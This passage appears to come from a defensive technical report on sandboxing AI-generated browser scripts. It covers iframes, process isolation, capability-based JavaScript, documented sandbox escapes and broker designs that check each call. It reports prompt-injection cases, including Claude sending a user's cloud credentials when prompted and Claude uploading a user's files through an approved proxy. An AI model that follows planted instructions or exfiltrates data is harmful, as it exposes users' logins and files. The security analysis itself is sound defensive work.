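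Messages from a sandboxed page are harder to check than most. MDN's *sandbox*, a page in Mozilla's reference for web developers, notes that every opaque origin appears to the receiver as "null". The extension therefore can't recognise its own sandbox by origin and must check which window sent the message. It also can't address a message to an opaque origin, so it has to send to whatever page is in the frame at the time. If the script has navigated the frame elsewhere, the next batch of private data goes to the new page, which is another reason to restrict where the frame can go.

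MDN is more cautious than Google and tells developers not to run untrusted code in a sandboxed page, because the page's address identifies the extension and could help someone track the user. Tracking is less harmful than a stolen login, and an extension that must run generated code has few better places to run it. Support outside Chrome is also newer. A request for Mozilla to add sandboxed pages to Firefox was still open in August 2025, though MDN now documents how they behave there.

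### Separate processes and the Spectre attacks

So far, each of these barriers has been a rule that the browser's own code enforces. Below the rules is a stronger barrier, the process, which is the unit by which an operating system keeps one running program out of another's memory. Chrome has long used several processes, but pages from different sites often shared one, especially when one page showed another in a frame. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, until version 67 the browser relied on the process that ran the pages to keep those sites apart. (Chromium is the open-source project on which Chrome is built.)

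In January 2018, researchers published the Spectre attacks, which made this arrangement unsafe. To save time, a modern processor guesses the result of a check, such as whether a position lies within a list, and carries on. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache, the processor's small store of recently used data. By measuring how long later reads take, a program can work out the contents of memory it had no right to read. JavaScript on a web page could do this too, and Packet Storm's *Chrome Adds Ambitious Browser Mitigation For Spectre* notes that it could expose the cookies and passwords of any other page in the same process.

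A browser can't repair the processor, so Chrome's engineers put other sites' data out of a page's reach. They had been working for several years on site isolation, which gives each site its own process, and The Register's *Google's ghost busters* (2018) reports that it was officially unveiled in July 2018. Chrome also keeps most sensitive data from other sites, such as HTML and JSON files, out of a page's process unless the server permits it. The main browser process checks each request from a page's process against the site that process belongs to, according to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*. An attacker who uses a bug to take over a page's process should still get only that site's data.

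A "site" here is broader than an origin. It covers a registered domain and everything under it, so a chat service's main page and a sandbox on one of its subdomains would count as one site. This matters for generated scripts because they often run in a frame whose content the host supplies. Chrome on desktop computers began putting sandboxed frames with an opaque origin in a different process from their host in version 127, in 2024. The change doesn't apply to frames with `allow-same-origin`, such as the MCP Apps proxy. A service that wants its proxy in a separate process should give it a different registered domain.

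Chromium gives a sandboxed frame in an extension page a separate process only if the developer has listed it in the manifest. A frame that has the `sandbox` attribute but isn't listed runs in the extension's own process, which also holds the extension's keys.

Other browsers have not gone as far. Firefox separates sites on desktop computers, but *Process-isolated sandboxed iframes*, Bruant's 2014 request that Mozilla do the same for sandboxed frames, was still open in June 2026. Safari is further behind. According to Chromium's documentation, WebKit, the engine of Safari and of Chrome on iPhones, does not yet support site isolation. WebKit's developers are building it, and *Add the most basic support for sharing a web process across sites* (Niwa, 2025) describes a plan to save memory by putting frames from several sites in one "slush bucket" process. The risk in Safari has been demonstrated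 by researchers, quoted by Orion Feedback, who used a Spectre-type attack called iLeakage to recover Gmail messages there.

| Browser | Gives each site its own process | Separates a sandboxed frame (opaque origin) from its host |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome on desktop | Yes | Yes, since version 127 |
| Chrome on Android, about 2 GB of memory or more | Some sites, mainly those where people log in | Only if the host's site is among them |
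| Chrome on Android with less memory, and web pages inside Android apps | No | No |
| Firefox on desktop | Yes | Not yet |
| Safari, and Chrome on iPhones | In development | No |

A host can therefore use the basic protections in any current browser: separate origins, the permissions of the `sandbox` attribute and CSP checks on ordinary requests. The host doesn't have to write these protections, and browser security teams repair them. MDN's *HTMLIFrameElement* dates wide support for the `sandbox` setting to July 2015. The host can't assume a separate process on every device, or consistent behaviour from sandboxed extension pages and the less common network channels.

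The lack of a separate process matters less when the script contains an ordinary mistake than when an attacker has tampered with it. A model that copies the wrong total or adds an unwanted field won't produce a Spectre attack by accident, and the same-origin rule holds against ordinary code even in a shared process. An attacker who controls a library that the script imports could try such an attack. A browser without this separation is noticeably less safe for a host that runs code from many sources alongside valuable logins.

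### A sealed script has nothing to work on

Kinlan's comparison with ordinary web pages fits the loan calculator almost perfectly. A sandboxed frame with a strict CSP may be enough protection for the many small apps like it.

This argument fits the shop owner's script badly, because a stranger's web page has no right to access the user's other tabs, while her script is useless without them. Kinlan has since written that sandboxing is "only half the battle" and that the other half is making the technology useful, in a passage quoted on a summary page for Kinlan's *The Browser as a Sandbox*.

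Her extension could read the order pages, pass their contents into the frame and write the returned rows to the spreadsheet. If it passes in only names and totals, the script has no home addresses to leak. But the extension would have to find each name and total on the page, which is the work she wanted the script to do. If it passes in the whole pages, the script could put the addresses into the rows it returns, and the extension would copy them into the spreadsheet.

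## The case for confining the code with restricted JavaScript

If the shop owner's extension runs the script in a frame, it must either pass in whole pages or do most of the script's work itself. Restricted JavaScript is a middle option. The host runs the script close to the page, in a restricted form of the language where it has no access to anything at first, and then gives it a few chosen objects. The shop owner's script might get one function that returns the name and total from an order page, and another that adds a row to the spreadsheet.

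Researchers call this the object-capability model. A capability is a reference that both names a resource and gives the right to use it. In ordinary JavaScript, any script on a page can use `document` to reach the page and `fetch` to reach the network, because the browser makes those names available to all code. In an object-capability language, a script can use them only if the host has supplied them. Safety then depends on which capabilities the host supplies, and nobody has to predict what the script will do with them.

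Operating-system designers used capabilities decades before the web existed. Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008) brought them to web pages with Caja, a Google project. They pointed out that people visit untrusted sites with JavaScript turned on and mostly stay safe, yet webmail, blogs and online documents strip scripts from third-party content. They argued that if those scripts were written in an object-capability language, the services could safely leave them in, and existing browsers could run them.

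### What researchers proved

*Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, 2010) gives the most exact definitions of authority and influence. It treats memory as a set of places that code can read or write. A program's authority is an upper bound on everything it could read or write from a given starting point, and one program can influence another by writing to a place that the other reads.

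They call a language authority-safe if it obeys two rules. Under "only connectivity begets connectivity", running one program leaves another's authority unchanged unless the first writes to something the second can read. Under "no authority amplification", a program can pass on only the access it has. Suppose program t runs and changes the memory from H to K. The authority of another program, u, must then satisfy

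auth(K, u) ⊆ auth(H, u) ∪ auth(H, t) ∪ new

In words, u ends up with no more than its own earlier authority, t's authority, and access to anything t has just created.

From these rules, Maffeis and colleagues proved that programs stay isolated if they start out unable to influence each other and have no authority over forbidden resources. The result holds for every program in the language. It avoids the limits Turing and Rice found because it bounds what a script can reach, which doesn't require working out what the script does.

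They also proved that the core of Cajita, the restricted language inside Caja, is capability-safe, which implies that it obeys both rules. But Cajita had no formal specification, so the proof covers a design they reconstructed from the code, not the code itself. They assumed that Caja's checking functions never give a script certain dangerous built-ins, such as `eval`. They also worked with a version of JavaScript that lacked many of today's features.

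Two systems already in use showed what could go wrong without such a proof. Yahoo's ADsafe confined advertisements, and Facebook's FBJS confined small applications on its pages. Maffeis and colleagues found that one function ADsafe exposed could return the page's global object, which gives access to everything else. Another function checked the type of element a script was trying to create, but the script could supply a harmless value for the check and a different one afterwards. In FBJS, applications shared built-in functions with the page, so an application could take over the page by altering a function that Facebook's own code later used. ADsafe's developer, Doug Crockford, promptly fixed it, while Facebook was still working on its repair when the paper appeared.

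### Working next to the page

The strongest argument for restricted JavaScript is that a script can work on the page itself. A script in a separate frame works on copies, and copying can be slow. Figma, which makes a browser-based design tool, spent about a month building plug-ins that ran in frames. Its *How to build a plugin system on the web and also sleep* reports that one large Microsoft file took 14 seconds to copy before a plug-in could start, which is too long for a user who only wants to swap two shapes.

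Frames also exchange messages asynchronously, so code has to request a value and wait for the reply. People who tried Figma's early version had trouble with this, and Figma expected many plug-in authors to be designers who might lack formal training in computer science. A model would handle this better, but its code would still work with data that may have changed since the host copied it.

The host can also control access in fine detail. It can give two scripts different versions of the same object, such as one that can only read a price and one that can change it. It can build a switch into a function and use it to disable the function when the task ends. *Object views* (Meyerovich and Miller, 2010) describes a library that wraps shared browser objects in this way, with separate rules for each recipient. A frame's permissions are much coarser, because the browser has no setting for access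 to a single column of a table.

### Four ways to take away the global objects

Every technique has to stop a script from reaching the global objects, which any code on a page can normally use by name.

Hardened JavaScript, formerly called Secure ECMAScript or SES, does this with frozen built-ins. JavaScript's built-in objects are shared, so all arrays, for example, get their methods from one object. The host first calls `lockdown`, which freezes these objects so that no script can alter them as the FBJS application could. It then runs the script in a compartment, an environment whose global names include only the standard built-ins and whatever the host adds. `lockdown` does not remove powerful objects from the host's own global scope, so a script that runs outside a compartment can still use them.

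Code in a compartment runs on the browser's own engine at close to normal speed. However, some libraries fail because they can't modify the built-ins, and an endless loop can still freeze the page. LavaMoat, a set of open-source security tools, uses the same technique, with rules the developer can configure, to protect applications from malicious code in the libraries they import. A host could restrict the charting library in a generated script the same way.

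Caja, now in Google's archive, rewrote each script as a function whose parameters were all the outside names the script used, so the host had to supply each one. It also replaced every read or write of an object's property with a call to a checking function, which by default allowed only properties on a list of harmless ones. Existing scripts usually needed a further translation that made them much slower. A former team member writes in *Google Caja* that JavaScript's own function for freezing objects is a direct result of Miller's advocacy. The work continued as Hardened JavaScript, with funding from the company Agoric.

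JailJS, which Zechner wrote for his browser extension, is an interpreter written in JavaScript. It turns the script into a tree of operations and carries them out one by one, much more slowly than the browser would. When the script uses a name, the interpreter looks it up in a list the host has filled. By default, the list includes arithmetic and date functions but leaves out the page and the network. Zechner also built JailJS because many sites have a CSP that blocks code arriving as text. An extension can add its own fixed code to any page, so it can add the interpreter, and the browser handles the script only as data.

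QuickJS is a complete JavaScript engine written in C. When a developer compiles it to WebAssembly, it runs inside the page but keeps all of a script's objects in its own block of memory. The page and network functions don't exist there, because the browser provides them, not the JavaScript language. The developer adds each function the script should have, and numbers and text pass between the page and the script as copies. The script runs more slowly than on the browser's engine, and the browser's debugging tools don't work on it by default.

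### What comes with the document object

Zechner shows why it is a mistake to give JailJS a page's `document` object, which scripts normally use to read and change the page. The object gives a script access to logins and the network as well as the one page the host meant to share. The script can get from the document to the window that contains it, and from there to the site's stored data. It can also send that data out by adding an image to the page, unless the site's CSP forbids it.

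In the capability framework of Maffeis and colleagues, the limit on an object's authority includes everything that code can reach from it by following references. A browser's `document` has many references, so that limit is broad.

The host could wrap the document in a filter that hides the window. But each element on the page has a reference back to the document, so the filter has to cover every element, every list of elements and every function that returns one. ADsafe failed in this way in 2010, when one of its functions returned an object with an unprotected page element inside. Even a filter that hides all those references must also control images, links and forms, which can send data out. Browser makers also keep adding features that the filter may need to cover. Zechner calls the task Sisyphean, and Meyerovich and Miller saw controlling every access as the main security problem for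 their wrappers.

Zechner's alternative is to keep the document out of the interpreter and supply a few narrow functions. His examples return the page's text, list its buttons, click the button with a given label and fill in a text box. These functions can access the document but return only text or nothing, so the script never gets a page element to start from.

The model already knows the browser's ordinary functions from its training, but it has to learn these new ones from its instructions. In October 2025, Zechner expected that it might use them less well. Newer models probably use them better, but when a task needs a function nobody foresaw, somebody still has to write it first.

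A narrow function can also do more than its name suggests. On the shop's admin site, "click this button" might refund an order or delete a customer. "Read text" returns all the text on the seventh order page, including the home address and the planted instructions. For her task, a function that returns only the name and total would be much safer.

### Figma's change of engine

After giving up on frames, Figma's engineers tested Duktape, a small JavaScript engine, compiled to WebAssembly. It worked, but they chose the Realms shim, a library from Agoric that ran plug-ins on the browser's own engine. Plug-ins ran at normal speed, and developers could use the debugging tools they knew.

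The shim intercepted every global name that a plug-in looked up and returned only those on a list. A plug-in could still reach JavaScript's built-ins through any object, even an empty one, so the shim took a second set of built-ins from a hidden frame so that the plug-in would find those copies instead of the originals.

Any object that crossed between the two sets could undo this separation. Figma's example is a function that writes messages to the browser's log. If the host created the function outside the sandbox and passed it in, a plug-in could follow its references to the original built-ins and reach the page. To prevent this, the function needed a wrapper created inside the sandbox. Figma didn't want its developers to have to remember this for every new function, so its engineers wrote a layer of about 500 lines that passed only numbers, text and opaque handles, as if the sandbox were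 a separate engine. With this layer, they could also replace the sandbox later without rewriting the functions.

On 14 September 2019, someone publicly reported a flaw in the shim Figma used to sandbox plug-ins, and private reports of several more flaws followed. Figma's *An update on plugin security* (2019) explains that the shim could confuse an object from inside the sandbox with one from outside, which could have let a plug-in escape. Figma stopped approving new plug-ins on the day of the public report. It later blocked updates to existing plug-ins too, because an update reached every user immediately.

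Agoric fixed the first flaw within a day. Figma meanwhile began moving plug-ins to QuickJS in WebAssembly and finished on 25 September, eleven days after the first report. It then checked the published plug-ins and found no evidence that any had exploited the flaws.

Figma kept QuickJS even though Agoric had repaired every known flaw in the shim. Because the new design was "intrinsically more secure", Figma accepted that some plug-ins would run more slowly. Objects inside QuickJS have a completely different form in memory from the browser's objects, so the two can't be mistaken for each other.

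This is weaker evidence against Hardened JavaScript, where the host and the script share one frozen set of built-ins, than against the shim, because there is no second set to mix up with the first. But both systems run the script on the host's engine, and in both the host must avoid giving the script an object through which it can reach the page.

### Escapes in 2026

Two other libraries have had serious flaws in the past year. One of them, vm2, runs untrusted JavaScript inside Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, so vm2's flaws do not directly affect browsers. It is still a useful comparison because it also runs trusted and untrusted code on the same engine. It wraps every object that passes between the two in a proxy, a stand-in that checks each use.

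According to heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*, vm2's developer, Patrik Simek, announced the end of the project in 2023, shortly after the discovery of a critical flaw that he did not fix. He revived it in October 2025, and a new critical escape was found in January 2026. In May, The Hacker News (2026) listed twelve more critical flaws, with severity scores from 9.1 to 10 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-47210* (2026) records another in June, and GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* includes a later escape that works on Node.js 26, bringing the total for 2026 to at least 15 flaws.

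Most of the flaws arose because an object crossed the boundary without proper wrapping. Three of the twelve flaws in May involved errors, which JavaScript creates when something goes wrong and passes to the code that handles them. Figma's engineers had already noted that errors need converting at the boundary.

One of the May flaws bypassed a fix from 2023, and the Node.js 26 escape bypassed another earlier repair. The June flaw depended on a recent WebAssembly feature, so a wrapper that covers every escape route today may miss one after the next engine update. Semgrep's *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2* cites vm2 contributor XmiliaH's explanation that Node.js intercepts some calls before the library can wrap their arguments. Simek expects people to find more escapes.

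SandboxJS is closer to browser use. Zechner named it as a stricter alternative to JailJS, though he also found serious bugs in it. At least five escapes from it became public in 2026. Several gave scripts access to the host's function constructors, built-ins that turn text into code running outside the sandbox:

- The library did not wrap the values that functions returned, so a script could obtain a constructor from them (GitLab's *CVE-2026-25520* (2026) describes the flaw).
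- Its list of safe replacements left out the constructors for asynchronous functions and two related kinds, as Vulners' *CVE-2026-23830* explains.
- A script could replace the method that the library used to check its list of permitted properties, which switched off the check. This is the flaw in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25586* (2026).
- GitLab's *CVE-2026-25587* (2026) reports that a script could overwrite part of a built-in object that the library treated as safe.
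- The library marked the host's built-ins as protected, but they lost the mark when a script put them in a list and took them out again, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25881* (2026).

Freezing the built-ins would have prevented the overwriting in the last two cases. Wrapping has to succeed every time an object crosses the sandbox boundary, and one miss can open the whole sandbox.

The counts also depend on how hard people look. A popular library that determined researchers study will have more known flaws than an obscure one, so a short list of advisories for another sandbox would not show that it is safer. The recurring cause of the flaws is better evidence than the totals. The flaws in ADsafe, FBJS, the Realms shim, vm2 and SandboxJS span more than fifteen years, and in each system a script got hold of an object that the designers meant to keep from it.

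### What a separate engine repairs

QuickJS in WebAssembly removes most of these routes. The engine contains no browser objects, and changes to its built-ins affect only other code in the same engine. A bug in QuickJS could let an attacker take control of the engine, but WebAssembly would still limit the attacker to the engine's memory and the functions the host supplied. The host can also set a time limit to stop endless loops. Willison has tried a similar design for Python outside the browser and reports that GPT-5.5 has so far failed to break out. That result is consistent with the design, though one model's attempts are weak evidence.

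The functions the host supplies remain a weak point, because they run outside the engine with the host's privileges. Like the code that handles messages from a frame, they must not insert the script's text into the page as markup. If the function for reading an order accepts any tab's number, the shop owner's script can also read a tab where her bank account is open.

Security depends heavily on details such as how a function handles values from the script. ADsafe's function for creating elements checked such a value, but the script could supply a different one after the check. A host using QuickJS can prevent this by copying the value out as text once, then checking and using that same copy. But the developer still has to write the function that way and decide which elements are harmless. Maffeis and colleagues suggest a safer form, in which the script's value only selects an entry from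 a fixed table of permitted elements, so a script that changes the value still can't create any other element.

Figma's plug-ins also needed windows and network access, which no sealed engine contains. Figma kept the code that edits the drawing in one sandbox and let it exchange messages with a separate frame, which has an opaque origin and can use the browser's other functions. A plug-in can therefore read a drawing in the sandbox and send it to a server from the frame without breaking either boundary.

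The shop owner's extension can avoid that risk because her task needs no general network access. If her script can call only the two functions it needs, it can't contact the unknown server in the delivery note, whatever code the model wrote. But the script specifies which tab to read and which spreadsheet to change, so the extension's own code has to check both.

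## The case for deciding outside the sandbox, call by call

When the shop owner's script asks to read a tab or add a row, a broker can decide whether to allow it. The broker is the part of the host that receives each request from the sandbox, checks it, and either carries it out or refuses it. It checks the request against a grant, which lists the operations and targets the script may use during a single run. The script can do what it likes inside the sandbox, because her shop and her spreadsheet change only when the broker acts.

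### Where the principle comes from

The idea goes back to military computing in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It had to assume that some of them would write programs to get at secret files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a safeguard called the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

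Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. It must be tamperproof. It must run every time, because any program that can skip it becomes part of the security system and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they can't know that it works. A Honeywell computer of the time failed all three. Its hardware kept each program within its own area of memory, but suspended that check while the operating system handled input and output. The operating system and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken in. A browser extension would fail the second requirement if its broker checked writes to a spreadsheet but another function accepted them unchecked.

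Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed principles for designing such protection. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. In a browser, the broker has to check the shop owner's seventh tab each time the script requests access to it, because the tab may have switched to her bank's site since the last check. Least privilege means that each program has only the privileges its job requires, so a script that adds rows gets no function for deleting them.

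Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to refuse access by default. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, so someone soon complains, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions can go unnoticed for years because ordinary users don't try forbidden things.

Complete mediation covers start-up as well as normal running. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project. An attacker could put a command in the settings, and it would run before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic received three reports of code running too early in this way between mid-2025 and January 2026. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading the settings.

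A program can also pass a check by using somebody else's privileges. Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

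The compiler had authority from both the user and its own licence, and no way to indicate which it was using. A browser extension is in the same position, because a script that can't open the bank tab may send the extension a request to open it. The broker must therefore check what this run of the script is allowed to read, which is much less than the extension is allowed to read.

Hardy's solution gives the compiler a capability for each file. A broker can do much the same by giving the script ten handles, "order 1" to "order 10". Only the broker holds the table that links each handle to a tab, so the script can't name the bank tab. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar arrangement in older operating systems, which kept each program's table of memory areas where programs couldn't change it.

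### Why the host's side is the better place

A host could instead put the checks inside the sandbox, as wrappers around the functions the script calls, but code that shares memory with a check may be able to alter the check, as one of the SandboxJS flaws allowed. A script in a separate frame can only send messages to the broker, so it can't rewrite the code that handles them.

QuickJS gives similar protection within a single page, because the functions the host supplies run outside the engine's memory. Restricted JavaScript and a broker can therefore both keep the check on the host's side of a boundary, whether that is an engine or a frame, so their supporters disagree less than they seem to.

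Deciding outside the sandbox also lets the host keep the accounts and keys it already holds, so the script can use them only by sending the host a request. Anthropic's Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's own password store and gives the virtual machine a limited token for one session, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's login. Agrawal (2026), in *Why, and how you need to sandbox AI-Generated Code?*, describes a similar method at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Generated code sends requests for outside services to a trusted parent program, which adds the key when it forwards them. Agrawal admits to sometimes passing the key to the generated code as a shortcut, which means one careless line can print it in a log.

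Some software needs a key to run. Willison likes how Deno Sandbox, a service launched in February 2026, handles this. The code receives a meaningless placeholder, and a proxy (a program that passes network requests along) replaces it with the real key only in requests to servers the developer has named.

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested what Claude Code would do when it had access to an employee's cloud login details. The researcher tricked the employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a step to send those details to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier that checks for the user's consent had no basis for blocking it. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped it.

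This argument is weaker for browser logins, because a script inside the shop's page can use the login without reading the cookie. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox fully protects an account only if the script also runs outside the page.

The host can also track the whole run, while a check on one function examines one request at a time. A request to add a ten-thousandth row looks like the normal request to add a tenth, even though that many rows is abnormal. The host can count the requests, detect that a tab has moved to another site since the run began, and add up what several frames do for the same task. If something looks wrong, it can delete the frame and cancel the token.

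### The broker as a new source of errors

The main objection is that a broker adds a message interface, and whoever writes it can make mistakes. Anthropic's experience supports this. The parts of its sandboxes that came from elsewhere, such as the virtual machine software, have been dependable, but the proxy Anthropic wrote itself to restrict code in Cowork to approved addresses failed.

Cowork can't work without Anthropic's own service, so that service's address was on the approved list. An outside report showed that a planted file could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account, and the proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the list. The proxy now accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token. Anthropic also now treats approving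 an address as granting every function available there.

The repaired check runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from any other customer's. So a broker may have to run closer to the code than Anderson's first requirement suggests, and a program that took over the whole virtual machine might be able to bypass the broker.

A broker can also have too much power. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to sandbox it. Anthropic warns that an injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Cowork's first version had no component that could make such an exception.

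The best answer to the objection is that a useful script needs some interface anyway. Willison (2026), in *Datasette Apps*, describes locking down his frames until the apps inside "couldn't do anything interesting at all". He then had to give them a way to make requests. The choice is therefore between a few named operations checked in one place and a large set of shared objects with checks scattered among them. A flaw is much easier to find in a broker with two operations than in a filter around a whole `document`.

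But a flaw in the broker can do more damage, because the broker acts with the host's logins. The case therefore depends on Anderson's demand for a small monitor. If developers add an operation every time a script needs one, the broker will eventually be too large for anyone to check.

### One call from start to finish

A broker for the shop owner's extension could handle each request like this:

```
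when message m arrives through port p:
    run  = runs[p]                       // unknown port: ignore
    op   = operations[m.name]            // unknown name: refuse
    args = op.standardForm(m.args)       // wrong type or extra field: refuse
    rule = run.grant.match(op, args)     // no matching rule: refuse
    reserve one use of rule              // limit reached: refuse
    if rule.needsApproval:
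        ask the user about op and args   // answer is no: refuse
    result = op.perform(args, hostCredentials)
    reply  = op.reduce(result)
    log run, op, args and outcome        // refusals go in the log too
    send reply to p
```

The first line inside the block identifies the sender. The broker can't tell sandboxed frames apart by origin, because their origin always appears as "null", but it can give each frame a private connection using the browser's MessageChannel API. Willison moved Datasette Apps to MessageChannel because the connection closes when the frame navigates to another page, so the new page can't send requests. The broker also uses the connection to identify which run sent a request and therefore which grant applies.

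The broker then looks up the operation by name. If the operations are stored in an ordinary JavaScript object, the lookup can also find inherited properties, such as `constructor`. A developer can avoid this by using a `Map`, which contains only the entries the developer added.

Next, the broker checks the type of each argument and puts it in a standard form. The same web address can be written in several ways, so a rule that matches only one of them is unreliable. For file paths, Anthropic points out that the host must follow any symbolic links (files that stand for another location) before it checks the path, since a link inside a permitted folder can lead out of it. The standard form for a new spreadsheet row should be plain text, so that the spreadsheet doesn't treat a customer name beginning with an equals sign as a formula.

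Requests with a name and separate fields are also safer than commands written as a line of text. Willison reports that the security firm PromptArmor found a flaw in Cortex, an agent from the data company Snowflake. Cortex ran `cat` commands, which display files, without asking for approval. But one command line can contain another command, and PromptArmor used this to get malware past the check. Snowflake has since fixed the flaw.

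The broker should reserve one of the uses a rule allows before it starts any slow work. Otherwise, a script could send a hundred requests at once, and all of them would pass a limit of ten because none had finished. If the rule requires approval, the user should see the arguments in their standard form. The broker then performs the action with the host's credentials and removes everything the script doesn't need from the result and from any error messages, which may quote the page.

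Agrawal recommends logging what code ran, when it ran, who started it and what it did. But Anthropic notes that if planted text leads a model to make a permitted call, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### Acting on what the broker checked

The action must use exactly the arguments that passed the check. If the broker reads a value from the script again after the check, the script can return a different one, which is the flaw ADsafe had. Messages between frames help because the browser copies ordinary data sent this way, and the script can't change the copy.

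What an argument refers to can still change after the broker checks it. Suppose the broker confirms that tab 7 shows an order, but the shop owner opens her bank in that tab before the broker reads it. Chrome gives every loaded page its own document identifier, so a broker that reads by this identifier instead of the tab number gets an error rather than her bank statement. Similarly, if the user approves a write to "Orders 2026", the broker must keep that spreadsheet's identifier and not search for the title again, because two spreadsheets can have the same title.

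### The ten orders again

The extension can prepare the shop owner's grant from her request and the tabs she selects, before a model reads any of the pages:

| Operation | Permitted target | Limit | What the script gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOrder` | The ten order pages | 10 calls | Customer's name and total |
| `appendRow` | The one spreadsheet | 10 rows, two cells each | Confirmation |

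The script first requests order 1. The broker finds the handle in its table, confirms that the tab still shows the same page, counts the first of the ten reads and gets the page's contents through her existing login. It returns the name and total to the script. The script puts them in an `appendRow` request, and the broker checks both values, counts the first write and adds the row with her spreadsheet login. After ten rounds, the broker has allowed twenty calls.

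Now suppose that the model read the seventh page while writing the script, and the delivery note led it to add a call that would send all ten names and totals to a stranger, using a messaging tool that the extension offers for other tasks. The broker recognises the operation but finds no rule for it in the grant, so it refuses the call and records it as the twenty-first entry in the log. The broker doesn't need to detect the injection, because it would refuse the call even if the model had added it unprompted. The host can also stop the run and alert the shop owner, since her request didn't call for a message.

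The home addresses stay out of the script because `readOrder` doesn't return them, though somebody had to write that function for this shop's pages.

Limits don't prevent every mistake. If the confirmation for the ninth row gets lost, the script may send that row again. The broker counts the repeat as the tenth write and rejects the real tenth order, so the spreadsheet ends up with one order twice and another missing. To prevent this, the broker can link each row to its order and answer a repeated request with the original confirmation.

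### rtrvr, Datasette Apps and Cowork

rtrvr is a commercial Chrome extension for jobs much like the shop owner's. Arjun (2026), in *Replacing browser-agent tool loops with eval() in a Chrome sandbox*, gives the example of a script that goes through open tabs, extracts sales leads, adds each one to a spreadsheet and enters the best in a customer database. rtrvr's developers want the model to write this loop once, because having the model choose every step is slow and expensive. It is also error-prone. Arjun cites an online comment about an agent that began to miss and repeat files after about 30 of roughly 200.

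The script runs in a hidden sandboxed frame with a small set of helper functions. Helpers that need a privilege send a request to the extension, which validates, executes and logs it, and can ask for approval. Arjun lists risks the frame doesn't prevent, including prompt injection, approval of a wrong action, and data leaving through a permitted tool. The extension is supposed to handle these with per-run grants, request format checks, time limits and trial runs. This is the vendor's description of its own design, and Arjun offers no security tests.

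One helper, `callTool`, can call any connected tool by name, so the grant has to list each tool separately. A grant that only named `callTool` would let through the message that the broker refused in the shop owner's case.

rtrvr first tries to run some generated page tools near the page, and can fall back on the sandbox when the site's rules block them. Arjun doesn't explain what limits the code when it runs near the page. If it can read and change the page directly, those actions never reach the broker, and the design fails Anderson's requirement that the check always run.

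Datasette Apps allows much less. Datasette is Willison's tool for publishing and exploring databases. An app can send a query to the surrounding page, which checks that the database is on the app's list before running it. These queries can only read data. To change data, the app must name a stored query that someone wrote in advance and approved for that app. In Willison's example, the stored query adds an item to a to-do list, and the app supplies only the title, due date and similar values. The page also shows the user a log of the app's queries.

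Even this small design had a confused deputy problem. Willison had Claude Fable 5 look for security problems, and it found that a user with few rights could write an app that collected all the data it could read and sent it to a server of their choice. An administrator who opened the app would unknowingly run the author's queries with administrator rights.

Willison fixed this by restricting who can add outside servers, so other users can choose only from a list that the administrator has approved. The tool that Datasette's AI agent uses to create apps enforces the same rules (Willison, 2026, *datasette-apps 0.1a2*). The fix closes the route by which the data left, but an app's queries still run with the visitor's rights. A stricter design would limit each app to data that its author may also read.

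Anthropic's brokers work at a lower level because Cowork and Claude Code run all kinds of programs. In Cowork, the user selects a folder, which can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, Claude Code's web version sends all traffic from git, the standard tool for storing versions of code, through a proxy, so the git login stays outside the sandbox. Anthropic's security documentation describes another proxy that can limit a stored key to one server, one part of that server, or read-only requests.

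Such rules suit a wide range of programs, but they give less detail about each action. Permission to send changes to a spreadsheet service may cover deleting a sheet as well as adding a row. Permission to call `appendRow` is much more precise, but somebody has to write and maintain that function.

### Rules that a model writes

All these designs need someone to write the grant. A host can't ask its developers to write one for every request, and most users wouldn't know how. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write the grant, then checks the model's later changes mechanically.

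A Progent policy is a list of rules that each allow or forbid a particular tool under stated conditions, such as when a message's recipient is Alice. The system checks the "forbid" rules first and refuses any call that no rule allows. The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it reads anything an attacker could control.

Some tasks need more permissions as they go along. A user might ask an agent to do the jobs listed in an email, and only the email reveals that one of them is to post a summary on Slack. An attacker's email can ask for new permissions too. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to compare each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

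A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy can take effect without approval only if it allows no call that the old one refused. This check works even if an attacker has completely misled the model that writes the policies, because the solver compares only the rules. Rice's theorem does not rule out this comparison, because the rules are far simpler than programs.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of prompt injection attacks. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, while ASB has ten scenarios and five types of attack. GPT-4o wrote the policies in all the tests below.

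| Test | Agent's model | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, first policy only | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 2.5% |
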